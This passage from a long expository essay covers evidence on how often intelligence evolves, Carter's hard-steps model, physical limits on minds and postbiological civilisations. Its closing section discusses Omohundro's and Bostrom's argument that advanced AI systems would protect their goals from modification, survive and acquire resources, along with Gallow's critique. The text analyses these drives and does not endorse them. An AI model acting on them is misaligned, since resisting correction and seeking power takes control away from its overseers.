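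In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) built a much larger atlas from 91,829 cells of adult chickens and compared it with similar data from mice and lizards. Nearly all the inhibitory types had a counterpart in mice, as did some excitatory types in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Many other excitatory neurons had diverged. Those in the ridge's main sensory areas, for example, most resembled cells in the mouse's piriform cortex, which processes smells. Part of birds' sensory circuitry may have evolved from a much older kind of smell neuron.

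The third team, led by Nikolai Hecker and Niklas Kempynck, used deep learning to study the DNA that controls brain development. Quanta Magazine reports that mice, chickens and humans share some of the stretches of DNA that influence how the neocortex or the ridge develops.

Taken together, the three studies suggest this division:

| Part of the system | Probable history in birds and mammals | Main evidence |
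|---|---|---|
| Inhibitory neurons | Mostly inherited | Similar gene activity in chicks, mice and lizards |
| Cell types of the hippocampus | Largely inherited | Similar gene activity and position |
| Some DNA that controls development | Inherited | Shared stretches in chickens, mice and humans |
| Excitatory neurons of the sensory circuits | Mostly evolved separately | Different gene activity, embryonic origin and order of formation |
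| Three-station arrangement | Probably evolved separately, but disputed | Similar adult wiring from different development |

Some details are still unsettled, even between the teams. Mammals produce many of their cortical neurons through intermediate progenitor cells, which multiply before they mature. Zaremba and colleagues found clear counterparts of these cells in chicks, while Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found only a few cells with some of the same features.

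The case for separate evolution depends heavily on Rueda-Alaña and colleagues' assumption that two animals that inherited a circuit from the same ancestor would still build it from the same embryonic region and in a similar order. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, does develop in nearly the same order across these animals. But some biologists would call two neurons the same type if they have similar patterns of gene activity, whatever their embryonic origin. Evolution could also change how an embryo builds a circuit without changing the circuit itself.

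The chicken atlas gives some reason to distrust similarities between adult cells. The hyperpallium and the nidopallium, which makes up most of the ridge, come from separate parts of the embryo and contain mostly different cells until late in development, but in adults several of their cell types are almost indistinguishable. The researchers compared which stretches of DNA were open for use in matching cells from the two regions and found no differences. The abstract of the *Science* version, also titled *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, cautiously concludes that position doesn't always dictate the gene activity behind a neuron's adult function. Apparently, neurons of different origin can come to look alike because they do similar work. This is easier within one chicken, where every cell has the same genome, than between a chicken and a mouse.

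Specialists still interpret the results differently. Maria Tosches, who studies vertebrate brain development, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Güntürkün thought the findings fitted Karten's ideas better, and Fernando García-Moreno, who worked on two of the studies, thought each man was partly right.

### Does the shared circuit mean that few designs work?

If birds and mammals reached the same arrangement with different cells, there may be few good ways to wire a vertebrate brain. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues explored this by simulating networks that grew as neurons were added at the times observed in chicks and mice. The chick and mouse networks developed similar spontaneous activity. When the researchers shuffled the order in which the stations formed, the real orders generally scored highest on a measure of network structure, which suggests that similar functional demands shaped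 both circuits. This evidence is modest, however, because the model's connections were random and the similarity in activity appeared at particular connection strengths.

Shared inheritance could also explain much of the resemblance. Both lineages started with a pallium, a thalamus that delivered sensory signals, and the same inhibitory neurons. The circuit may have been easy to evolve from these parts, which would make this a case of parallelism. An arrangement that receives, combines and sends signals is also so coarse that an engineer designing a robot's control system might well choose it without knowing anything about brains.

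The studies are more useful for ruling out requirements. Crows show that advanced intelligence needs neither a six-layered cortex nor a large brain, though a forecaster might have guessed from the human case that it needs both.

None of the three studies is about advanced intelligence. They compare brain circuits in chickens, mice and lizards, not the behaviour of crows and chimpanzees. The family tree is better evidence that advanced intelligence evolved twice. The lizard-like ancestor was presumably much less clever than a raven or an ape, whether or not it already had the three-station circuit, so the two lineages must have become cleverer separately. If Karten is right, they still did so separately, but with more of their circuitry in common.

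### Octopuses and insect colonies

Octopuses are much more distant relatives. Mills and colleagues describe their last common ancestor with mammals as presumably a tiny marine worm without much intelligence. Yet octopuses escape from aquarium tanks, unscrew jar lids and carry shells to use as shields. An octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, which can control much of their own movement. Most octopuses also live alone and die within a few years, so flexible problem-solving does not seem to require a single dominant brain, a rich social life or a long childhood.

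The worm probably had nerve cells, though, so octopuses are good evidence that complex brains can evolve repeatedly in animals with neurons, but not that neurons would evolve again. Tosches thinks that vertebrates have few ways to build an intelligent brain, and calls the possibilities outside the vertebrates "a wild west". If biologists found the same circuit in octopuses as in crows and apes, that would be much stronger evidence of a general constraint than the resemblance between birds and mammals.

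Social insects differ from us in organisation as well as anatomy. When a honeybee swarm needs a new home, scouts search for cavities and return to dance on the surface of the swarm. A scout that finds a better site dances longer, so more bees go to inspect it and then dance for it themselves. Once enough scouts have gathered at one site, they prompt the whole swarm to fly there. The swarm chooses among several sites, though no individual bee needs to have compared them.

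Colonies with workers that mostly don't reproduce have evolved several times, in ants, termites, some bees and wasps, and naked mole-rats. This makes it reasonable to expect group decision-making on other planets with animal life. It is weaker evidence for colonies with general intelligence. Bee swarms are very good at choosing nest sites, but there is no sign that a swarm can deal with as wide a range of new problems as a crow can. An individual bee, which can learn colours, smells and routes, may even be more flexible in some ways than its colony. Anyone who forecasts a planetary hive mind has to assume that collective intelligence can become much more general than it has so far in any insect colony.

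### What has happened only once

Most abilities that people once thought distinctively human also exist in other animals. Apes, crows and octopuses use tools. Wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes can follow another's gaze. Alex, an African grey parrot, could count and identify objects. Mills and colleagues cite a comparative survey by Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke, who found some precursor in other species for every higher cognitive ability in humans.

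Large-scale cumulative technology, in which each generation improves on what it inherits until nobody could reinvent the result alone, seems to have appeared only once. Other animals pass on learned behaviour, but none has accumulated anything like metallurgy. The difference may lie in a combination of abilities rather than any single one. If five necessary abilities each appeared independently in a tenth of animal lineages, all five would appear together in only one lineage in 100,000. The true figure would be higher, because clever animals tend to have several of these abilities, which means the abilities are not independent.

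Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence could have evolved several times among hominins, the group that includes humans and Neanderthals, before *Homo sapiens* displaced the others. But hominins shared hands, large brains and a recent ancestor, so these would hardly be independent cases.

### Simpson and Mayr against Sagan

In *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964), the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson attacked the idea that intelligence is common in the universe. By a humanoid he meant a creature with intelligence comparable to ours, whatever its body looked like. He argued, as Gould later did, that humans evolved only because of an extremely long chain of particular events, which another planet would never reproduce in full. He therefore thought astronomers were wrong to assume that life would eventually lead to humanoids.

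The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr also judged how likely a trait was to evolve by counting how often it had done so. Eyes have evolved dozens of times, so he considered their evolution "not at all improbable". But in an exchange with the astronomer Carl Sagan in the 1990s, he estimated that as many as 50 billion species might have lived on Earth, and observed that only one had developed the intelligence needed for a civilisation.

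Sagan replied that life on another planet need not repeat the human route to intelligence. There might be many routes, each unlikely, with a substantial combined probability. For example, if there were 10,000 independent routes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance that life would take at least one would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Sagan's reply to Simpson is a good one, because showing that our own history was improbable doesn't show that intelligence was. But Sagan also had to show that other routes to intelligence exist. Crows and octopuses suggest that several routes lead part of the way, but they don't show that any of these would go on to produce a species that builds radio telescopes.

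Mayr's count is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of his 50 billion species were microbes, plants or insects with no realistic chance of building a civilisation soon, and closely related species are not separate trials. The first technological species on a planet will also be alone for a while. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. If such species arose at random about once every 50 million years, the chance of another one appearing within that time would be about 0.6 per cent.

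The long period before humans is harder for Sagan to explain. At the same rate, about eight technological species should have appeared in the last 400 million years, and the chance of none appearing would be about 0.03 per cent. One may have appeared and left no trace. Mills and colleagues point out that palaeontologists have hardly looked, and that the remains of an ancient industrial civilisation could be missing or hard to recognise. An earlier civilisation might also have changed the planet so much that humans never evolved, in which case we would not be here to find evidence of it.

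### Carter's hard steps

That last possibility is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only histories that produce observers are ever observed. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the same kind of reasoning to argue that human origins were improbable. He began with the coincidence that humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, which is within a factor of about two of the Sun's stable lifetime, which he put at about 10 billion years. He saw no reason why the pace of evolution should be connected to the lifetime of a star.

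Carter considered how long evolution would typically take to produce intelligent observers. If it took far less time than the Sun allows, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically took about as long as the Sun allows, the match between the two timescales would be an unexplained coincidence. If it typically took far longer, most planets would run out of time before observers evolved, and on the few where observers did evolve, they would probably appear after much of the available time had passed. Carter chose this last explanation and concluded that creatures like us must be very rare.

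He supposed that evolution had to pass through a few hard steps, transitions that were essential for observers to evolve but unlikely to happen within the planet's habitable lifetime. Easy steps can be ignored in the calculation because they happen almost as soon as they become possible.

The mathematics is fairly simple. If a step has an average waiting time of 100 billion years, its chance of happening in any one billion years is about 1 per cent. Now take n hard steps that have to happen in order, with average waiting times τ₁, τ₂ and so on up to τₙ. The chance of completing them all by time t is approximately

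P(t) ≈ tⁿ / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ).

If five steps each take 100 billion years on average, the chance of completing them all in 5.5 billion years is about 4 in a billion. The chance grows as the available time raised to the power of the number of steps, so a planet with twice as much time would be 2⁵, or 32, times as likely to succeed.

Observers exist only on the planets that succeed. Call the habitable period T. Among the planets that succeed within T, the share that had already done so by time t is

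P(t) / P(T) = (t/T)ⁿ.

The average date of the last step on those planets is therefore nT/(n + 1). The gaps between steps average T/(n + 1), and so does the time between the last step and the end of the habitable period. This is because a very unlikely event that happened during a period was about equally likely to have happened at any point in it. Five such events in order divide the period into six parts with the same average length.

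The waiting times drop out of this second formula, so the expected dates stay the same however hard the steps are. If each of the five steps were ten times harder, observers would be 100,000 times rarer, but those who existed would find the same sort of history. They therefore couldn't conclude that intelligence is common just because their own past looked easy.

Carter assumed that Earth would remain habitable for the Sun's full 10 billion years. One hard step would then put humans at 5 billion years on average, two at 6.7 billion and three at 7.5 billion, so he thought there had been only one or two. As noted earlier, more recent models give the biosphere much less time. If T is 5.5 billion years, the figures in billions of years are:

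| Hard steps (n) | Average date of last step | Average gap | Typical spread of either (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A popular list of candidate steps also has five entries: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Mills and colleagues calculate that these events are 0.84 billion years apart on average, close to the model's prediction of 0.92 billion. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, which is also close to the model's prediction of 4.6 billion.

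The two numbers are almost the same piece of evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it seems. If the last of five steps happens 4.5 billion years after the planet forms, the average gap must be about 0.9 billion years, counting the time before the first step. The date is also weak evidence about the number of steps, because under the formula above it is only about 2.2 times as probable with five steps as with one.

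The model predicts that the gaps between steps will be equal when averaged over many planets, but will vary on any one planet, with a spread of about 0.8 billion years. The gaps between the five candidates have a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion years, so they are more regular than the model would usually produce. With so few gaps, this could easily be chance, but their regularity still isn't strong evidence for hard steps.

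The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed ten candidate steps in 1986, and required each to be unique in the history of life, to depend on many genes, and to be essential for an intelligent species. Because they selected the steps partly for having happened only once, the steps' uniqueness isn't independent evidence that they were improbable.

### Windows of habitability

Mills and colleagues think all five events could have been likely, though they don't claim to have refuted Carter. They have to explain why each event seems to have happened only once and why humans appeared so late.

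Some events may look unique because the evidence of other cases has disappeared. Plants and algae photosynthesise with structures descended from bacteria that one of their ancestors absorbed more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely treated this as a single event until they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had acquired similar structures from different bacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three species of photosynthetic *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the amoeba had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would almost certainly not have been able to identify a second origin from its fossils.

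The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij looked for this problem more generally in 2006. He found that supposedly unique innovations were significantly more likely than repeated ones to date from before about 540 million years ago. He also found that many lineages with a repeated innovation contained five species or fewer, so those lineages could easily have vanished. Both results fit the idea that evidence of failed or minor attempts has been lost over time, but they don't prove it, because the earliest innovations could also have been the hardest to evolve.

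In other cases, the first success may have prevented a second. Once oxygen-producing bacteria were widespread, any newcomer with a cruder version of their chemistry would have had to compete with them. Their oxygen also destroyed the conditions in which life had begun, so life may have been likely to start on the early Earth but almost unable to start again later. Humans may also have prevented other toolmaking species from evolving by occupying most of the land and killing their competitors.

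Mills and colleagues argue that humans arrived late because each evolutionary event that led to them had to wait until the environment allowed it. Oxygen is the clearest example. The highest permanent settlements suggest that humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only 420 to 400 million years ago, so Earth was unsuitable for humans for about 91 per cent of its history. Open fires need about 88 per cent. Complex cells probably needed no more than 0.4 per cent, but even that was not reliably available until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago.

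On this account, our ancestors may have evolved fairly quickly each time a new window opened. Carter had rejected the idea that observers evolve quickly, because he couldn't think of a reason for a long delay. The slow build-up of oxygen is a plausible reason.

It doesn't fully remove his coincidence, because we can still ask why oxygen took billions of years to accumulate on a planet that would be habitable for only about 5.5 billion. If the answer depends on the cooling of the Earth's interior or the chemistry of its rocks, oxygen might accumulate much faster on another planet, or never. Mills and colleagues accept this. They note that in some models high oxygen is only a matter of time once photosynthesis exists, but that if the rise of oxygen was improbable, there would be hard steps in geology instead of biology.

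Oxygen levels also don't explain most of the delay over the last 400 million years. For most of that time, the air had enough oxygen for a human-like animal, yet none seems to have appeared until very recently. This delay is short compared with the life of the planet, so it doesn't show that the final step was hard in Carter's sense. But it does mean that knowing when conditions became suitable isn't enough to predict when, or whether, a technological species will evolve.

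Astronomers could eventually use telescopes to distinguish between these explanations, because other planets' histories, unlike Earth's, did not have to produce observers. If the origin of life was a hard step, few Earth-like planets should have gases that indicate life. If photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen was hard, many planets might resemble the early Earth, but few would have oxygen-rich air. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen should be common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets, and signs of technology should be fairly common too. Looking for signs of technology is the most direct test of the last step, though astronomers could easily miss a short-lived or quiet civilisation.

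Life on Mars would also be informative if it had started independently. Meteorites have carried rock between Mars and Earth, so biologists would first have to rule out a common origin. On Earth, geologists can determine more precisely which conditions each event required and when those conditions first existed. If they found that an event could have happened two billion years before it did, the case that it was a hard step would become stronger.

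### How our own existence distorts inferences about form

Observation selection affects predictions about what intelligent creatures will be like, as well as how common they are. All our ancestors survived long enough to reproduce, and every transition needed for our existence took place, so we can easily mistake our history for a list of requirements for intelligence. Humans have backbones, warm blood and two free hands, and we know of no technological species without them. But with only one such species, we can't tell which of these features helped it to develop technology and which it merely inherited. Intelligent observers with a very different anatomy might make the same mistake about their own features.

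The list of hard steps has the same weakness. It includes the origin of animals because humans are animals. At least four other groups, including land plants and some fungi, have evolved complex multicellular bodies. None has produced a technological species on Earth, but we don't know whether one could on a planet without animals. If one could, observers could exist without animals, and the improbability of animals evolving would be weaker evidence about how many observers exist.

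Population size can introduce a further bias. Most people live in countries with more inhabitants than the median country, so a randomly chosen person's home is a poor guide to the typical country. The cosmologist Fergus Simpson applied this reasoning to other planets in *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets* (2016). If we are typical of all intelligent individuals, we probably belong to one of the more numerous species, and small animals tend to be more numerous than large ones. He concluded that most intelligent species should have bodies heavier than 300 kilograms. The argument assumes that we are a random sample of all intelligent beings, which philosophers dispute, and that a pattern among Earth's animals holds on other worlds. Still, it shows that the human body could be a biased guide to other intelligent species even if humans were typical individuals.

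Crows and octopuses are less affected by this bias. Humans could presumably have evolved even if they had not become intelligent, so their intelligence is better evidence than ours of how readily minds evolve among animals with neurons. But they evolved on a planet that had to be suitable for us, with plenty of oxygen and a long history of animal life. If most planets with life have neither, even a dozen intelligent lineages on Earth would not show that intelligence is common elsewhere.

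## What physics, selection and goals require of any advanced mind

Crows, octopuses and laboratory bacteria all belong to one history of life, which limits what we can learn from them about minds with a different history. Some forecasters therefore start instead from principles that should hold on any planet, such as the laws of thermodynamics or the logic of pursuing a goal, and work out what these imply for minds. Four such arguments have been influential, and they differ a good deal in how much they assume.

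### Heat and the speed of light

The argument from physics has the safest premises:

1. Every mind runs on some physical system that stores and processes information.
2. Erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat.
3. No signal travels faster than light.
4. Therefore a given supply of energy pays for only so much erasure, and a very large mind can't also be quick and tightly integrated.

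A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and erasing it means resetting the memory that holds it, whatever the answer was. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that each erasure must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, that comes to

(1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

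The minimum energy needed to erase one bit is tiny. The human brain uses about 20 watts, which at body temperature would be enough to erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits every second. This limit matters more for hypothetical minds that use the output of a whole star.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit rises with temperature, so thinking can take less energy in the cold. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury use this to suggest where astronomers should search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The coldest natural place to dump heat is the background radiation that fills the universe, at about 2.7 K, where a joule could erase about 110 times as many bits as at room temperature. Starlight keeps every solid body in the Galaxy slightly warmer than that, but it weakens towards the Galaxy's edge, so they expect advanced civilisations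 to drift outwards until matter becomes too scarce.

The premise about erasure has a well-known exception. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle do any calculation reversibly, without erasing anything, if it keeps enough of a record to run every step backwards. Landauer's minimum therefore applies only to erasing information, and a mind could do a lot of thinking between erasures. It would still have to erase something eventually, because a creature in a changing world keeps taking in new information and has a finite memory. Correcting errors also requires erasure.

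We can infer more about form from signal delay. A mind as wide as Earth's orbit would be about 300 million kilometres across. Light travels 300,000 kilometres a second, so a signal would take about 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, to cross it. A nerve signal can cross a human brain in about a hundredth of a second. If a thought that takes a person one second needs a hundred crossings, the same thought would take the giant mind 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

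Its parts could be very fast, though. If one region thought a million times faster than a person, it could do about 32 years of human thinking while it waited for a signal from the far side, so it would have to make nearly all its decisions alone.

A mind of this size could be a slow individual, a community of fast individuals, or a combination of the two, with quick local thinking and slow deliberation across the whole. It couldn't be a single fast individual. Octopuses have a mild version of the combined arrangement because their arms control much of their own movement, though the speed of light isn't the cause in their case.

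Distant parts can agree despite the delay. If they started with the same goals and information, they could cooperate without constant messages, as two people can carry out a plan without telephoning each other. Whether they would count as one mind depends partly on what we mean by a mind.

There is also a trade-off between heat and delay. A mind that used the Sun's entire output would have to get rid of the same amount of heat. A surface of area A at temperature T radiates σAT⁴ watts, where σ is a constant, so cold surfaces radiate very little. Halving the temperature halves the energy needed for each erasure, but the mind then needs a radius four times as large, so signals take longer to cross it. The table assumes a thin spherical shell around the Sun that radiates perfectly from its outer surface.

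| Temperature of the shell | Minimum heat per erased bit (joules) | Radius (Earth–Sun distances) | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 394 K | 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 | 17 minutes |
| 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.7 | 29 minutes |
| 100 K | 9.6 × 10⁻²² | 15 | 4.3 hours |
| 30 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²² | 170 | 2 days |

A star-powered mind therefore has to give up either efficiency or speed, and this constraint would apply to any species anywhere. Physics rules out some forms of mind, but it doesn't imply that advanced minds will be large, cold or efficient. A civilisation could stay far from all these limits for as long as it lasted. Ćirković and Bradbury can predict a drift towards the edge of the Galaxy only because they also assume that advanced civilisations badly want to compute efficiently.

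### Natural selection wherever there is life

Biologists have a general argument of their own:

1. Natural selection happens wherever things copy themselves, the copies inherit variations, and some variants leave more copies than others.
2. Natural selection is the only known process that produces the appearance of design without a designer.
3. Any designer must itself have evolved, or have had a designer that did.
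4. Therefore complex life on any planet either evolved by natural selection or came from something that did.

The first premise does not depend on DNA, carbon or water. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum relies on this generality in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020) when he argues that zoologists can predict something about how alien animals move, communicate and live together.

The second premise has held up well so far, but it could be wrong, since a process biologists haven't thought of might have the same effect. A more common worry is that people might refuse to call anything "life" unless it had evolved, which would make the argument circular. It isn't completely circular, because some people would count a simple molecule that copied itself perfectly as alive, even though it would never evolve. The conclusion applies only to things complex enough to look designed.

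The same reasoning yields a forecast about organisation. On Earth, some of the largest jumps in complexity happened when units that had reproduced separately began to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes formed genomes, cells formed bodies and insects formed colonies. Selection usually favours units that copy themselves at the expense of their neighbours, so such a merger lasts only if something aligns the interests of the parts. A human body grows from one cell, so its cells share their genes and gain no evolutionary advantage by competing. In the colonies from which today's ant colonies evolved, the queen had mated with a single male, so the workers were closely related. Mitochondria and the rest of the cell are not related, but neither can reproduce without the other.

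If this theory is right, a complex alien should also consist of parts whose ancestors lived independently, perhaps with smaller parts of the same kind inside them, and each level should have something that prevents conflict. The most likely mechanism is a bottleneck, such as the single cell from which a human body grows. This is a medium-grained forecast, much more specific than the claim that the alien evolved. It could fail if a single replicator somewhere grew specialised organs without any merger. It describes what complex life will be like if it arises, but doesn't predict that it will arise.

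Selection also gives some clues about goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) writes in *The Superintelligent Will* that it would be unsurprising if an intelligent alien had motives related to food, temperature, injury, predators or offspring. A member of a social species might also resent free-riders or care about its reputation.

He doesn't extend this to artificial minds. Selection acted on the designers of a built mind, but they may have given it features that selection would never have favoured. The forecast for such minds then depends on whether selection resumes once they can redesign themselves.

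Ćirković and Bradbury expect evolution to become intentional at that point, with minds deliberately passing on improvements they have made. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) reports that the biologist Julian Huxley thought natural selection would have no part in this stage of human evolution. I think this goes too far, because deliberate design only changes where new variants come from. If many redesigned minds copy themselves and compete for limited energy, the kinds that leave more copies will still become more common.

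Suppose that one mind in a million has a disposition that gives it 1 per cent more copies than the others in each round. The ratio of minds with the disposition to minds without it then grows by 1 per cent per round. Minds with the disposition make up half the population after about 1,400 rounds, even if all the others consider copying pointless.

Selection would stop if copying became perfect. Digital minds could check each copy against the original and correct every error, leaving no variation to select. They could also agree to limit copying, but they would need a way to enforce the agreement.

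Selection between rivals would also stop if one power prevented all competition. Bostrom calls this a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In an earlier essay, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he worried that unrestrained competition might favour beings without consciousness or anything else people value, and argued that only a singleton could reliably steer evolution away from this. A singleton's features would depend on how it arose and what it wanted, so the theory of natural selection would be little help in predicting them.

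Even a singleton might have trouble controlling its own parts, as a body does with cancer cells. An order takes about 1,000 seconds to cross Earth's orbit but roughly 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so a power that had spread that far couldn't supervise its outposts and would have to rely on giving them goals that they would keep. Anyone who uses natural selection to forecast the distant future therefore has to predict first whether power will stay divided, and can't do that from evolutionary theory.

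### The argument for a postbiological universe

The historian of science Steven J. Dick argued in 2003 that most intelligence in the universe may consist of machines. His reasoning, which other writers have since developed, goes roughly as follows:

1. If there are other technological civilisations, most of them are much older than ours.
2. Cultural evolution changes a technological species far faster than biological evolution does.
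3. Civilisations improve their intelligence as far as they can.
4. Machines can be more intelligent than evolved brains.
5. Therefore most advanced minds in the universe are probably postbiological.

The philosopher Susan Schneider defends a similar conclusion with what she calls the short window observation. Humans began to build computers within decades of their first radio broadcasts, so the period in which a species has advanced technology but still thinks with evolved brains may last only a few centuries. For example, if that period lasted 300 years and a typical civilisation lasted a million years, a civilisation picked at random would have a 0.03 per cent chance of being in it.

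The premise about age rests partly on astronomy. Ćirković cites an estimate that the typical Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth, and infers that the typical technological civilisation is older than ours by the same amount. This follows only if civilisations last and Earth's timing was typical, and Carter's reasoning about hard steps calls the typical timing into question. If most civilisations collapse within a few thousand years, nearly all those that arose on the older planets will already be gone.

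Dick's third premise, which he calls the Intelligence Principle, is that cultures change mainly because they try to preserve and extend what they know and how well they think. In his words, "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". This is a very strong claim to make about every civilisation when we know of only one. Even humans don't always behave this way, since they have other uses for their money and time, and a species already clever enough to get what it wanted might see no reason to continue.

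Ćirković disputes a related assumption, that advanced civilisations will spread across the Galaxy. Many writers explain human expansion by natural selection, which favoured those of our ancestors who wanted territory and children. Ćirković accepts this explanation but points out that a postbiological civilisation would have no genes to pass on and no biological niche to fill, so the usual reason for expecting it to expand would not apply. He thinks enthusiasts for a postbiological future have imagined new means to "the same old" biological ends.

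He contrasts two extreme models. An "empire-state" keeps colonising new stars for their resources. A "city-state" stays in or near its home system and concentrates on using what it has more efficiently. He thinks the second is much more likely, for several reasons:

- Spreading out slows communication between the parts and so makes computing less efficient.
- A civilisation could draw on local energy for a very long time. Fusion in stars converts less than 1 per cent of their mass into usable energy, while the gravitational field of a dead star holds at least ten times as much.
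- Small probes could gather information about the Galaxy without colonies.
- A civilisation that used the energy of a whole galaxy should be visible from far away, and preliminary searches of other galaxies have found none.

The case against a biological urge to expand is good, but it also applies to the Intelligence Principle, which Ćirković accepts as a possible guide to postbiological behaviour. Curiosity and respect for cleverness also evolved in humans, and it isn't obvious why an ambition to think better should survive the transition to postbiological life if an ambition to own more does not. Ćirković admits that nobody can be sure of having escaped this sort of bias.

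His claim that biological motives will fade is also less certain than he suggests. Bostrom points out that a machine copied closely from a human brain might inherit that person's motives and keep some of them even after becoming much more intelligent, though he warns that copying and later enhancement could easily corrupt them. The motives of a postbiological mind would therefore depend on how it came about, and can't be inferred from the fact that it is postbiological.

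Even a few expansionist civilisations would also be a problem for the city-state model. If 1 per cent of civilisations expanded and the rest stayed at home, the expanders would eventually occupy most of the available space. Ćirković and Bradbury complain that rival explanations of the silent sky usually have to apply to every civilisation, but their own account seems to have the same weakness. Ćirković mentions the possibility that efficient civilisations might contain their expansionist neighbours, but to do so they would have to be able to act beyond their own systems.

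Our failure to detect other civilisations is only weak evidence for city-states, because a galaxy full of compact, efficient civilisations would look much the same through our telescopes as a galaxy with none.

A civilisation might also expand without a biological urge to do so, because extra energy could be useful whether it wanted to calculate, make art or protect itself. This leads to the most general of the four arguments.

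### Open goals and common means

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence doesn't specify any particular goals. Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Such skill can serve any purpose, so a very intelligent agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach.

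Some philosophers object that a sufficiently rational being would see that such a life is pointless, or would understand morality and be moved by it. Bostrom replies with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning, and how effectively he acts depends on his planning.

The thesis has exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only a claim about what is possible. Natural selection, training and deliberate design make some goals far more likely than others, so a forecaster who knows how a mind arose needn't treat every goal as equally probable.

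In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that we can predict some of what an unfamiliar mind would do even if its final goals are open. He identified several "drives", tendencies that will be present in sufficiently advanced AI systems unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. According to Omohundro, such systems will try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. In the transcript of a talk with the same title, Omohundro (2009) also claimed that almost all sufficiently powerful systems would converge on a particular architecture as they learned and improved.

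Bostrom's version of the argument doesn't depend on the mind being artificial:

1. An advanced mind has some final goal that concerns the future, and is good at choosing means.
2. For almost any such goal, the mind is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps the goal, becomes more capable and gains resources.
3. Therefore almost any advanced mind will probably pursue these instrumental subgoals.

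The first premise could be false of some minds. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why an intelligent system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything. He sets this question aside for the sake of argument, but a forecaster can't, because the argument doesn't apply to advanced minds that have no lasting goals.

Bostrom himself lists exceptions to the second premise. An agent might change its final goals to make itself trustworthy, for instance by valuing promises for their own sake and letting others verify the change. It might also drop part of a complicated goal if storing that part would use more resources than it was likely to be worth. Survival may also mean something different for software. A program that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy, and programs that swap memories and skills might work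 more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. Bostrom suggests that a continuing goal would then identify an individual better than its body or memories would. If he's right, knowing that an advanced mind would try to survive doesn't tell us much about how it would be organised.

Gallow's main objection is that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. A machine whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time if it stopped to develop advanced technology. To predict that a mind will seek resources, we need to know what it would give up or risk by seeking them, which depends on its goals.

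Gallow then asks how much instrumental rationality predicts by itself. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, and represents this ignorance by giving every possible outcome W a random score D(W). The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which for an act A is

the sum over all outcomes of D(W) × P(W if A).

Random desires are as likely to favour one of two acts as the other, whether or not one involves seizing power. With three or more options, Gallow finds a slight bias towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain outcome gets that outcome's score, which may be very high or very low, while an act with four equally likely outcomes gets the average of four random scores, which tends to be middling and so is less often the best. If the scores follow a bell curve and the agent has one certain act and two of these uncertain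 ones, it will choose the certain act about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent.

He also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent that keeps its desires can later choose between two outcomes, while one that changes them will get a fixed third outcome. If the three outcomes' scores are independent and come from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that the highest belongs to one of the two outcomes open to the agent that keeps its desires.

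The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered ten prizes, one each day, and taking a prize ends the game. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent will wait 90 per cent of the time. This resembles a drive to keep one's options open, but it needn't favour survival. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Because roulette can lead to many more choices, an agent with random desires will often prefer to play.

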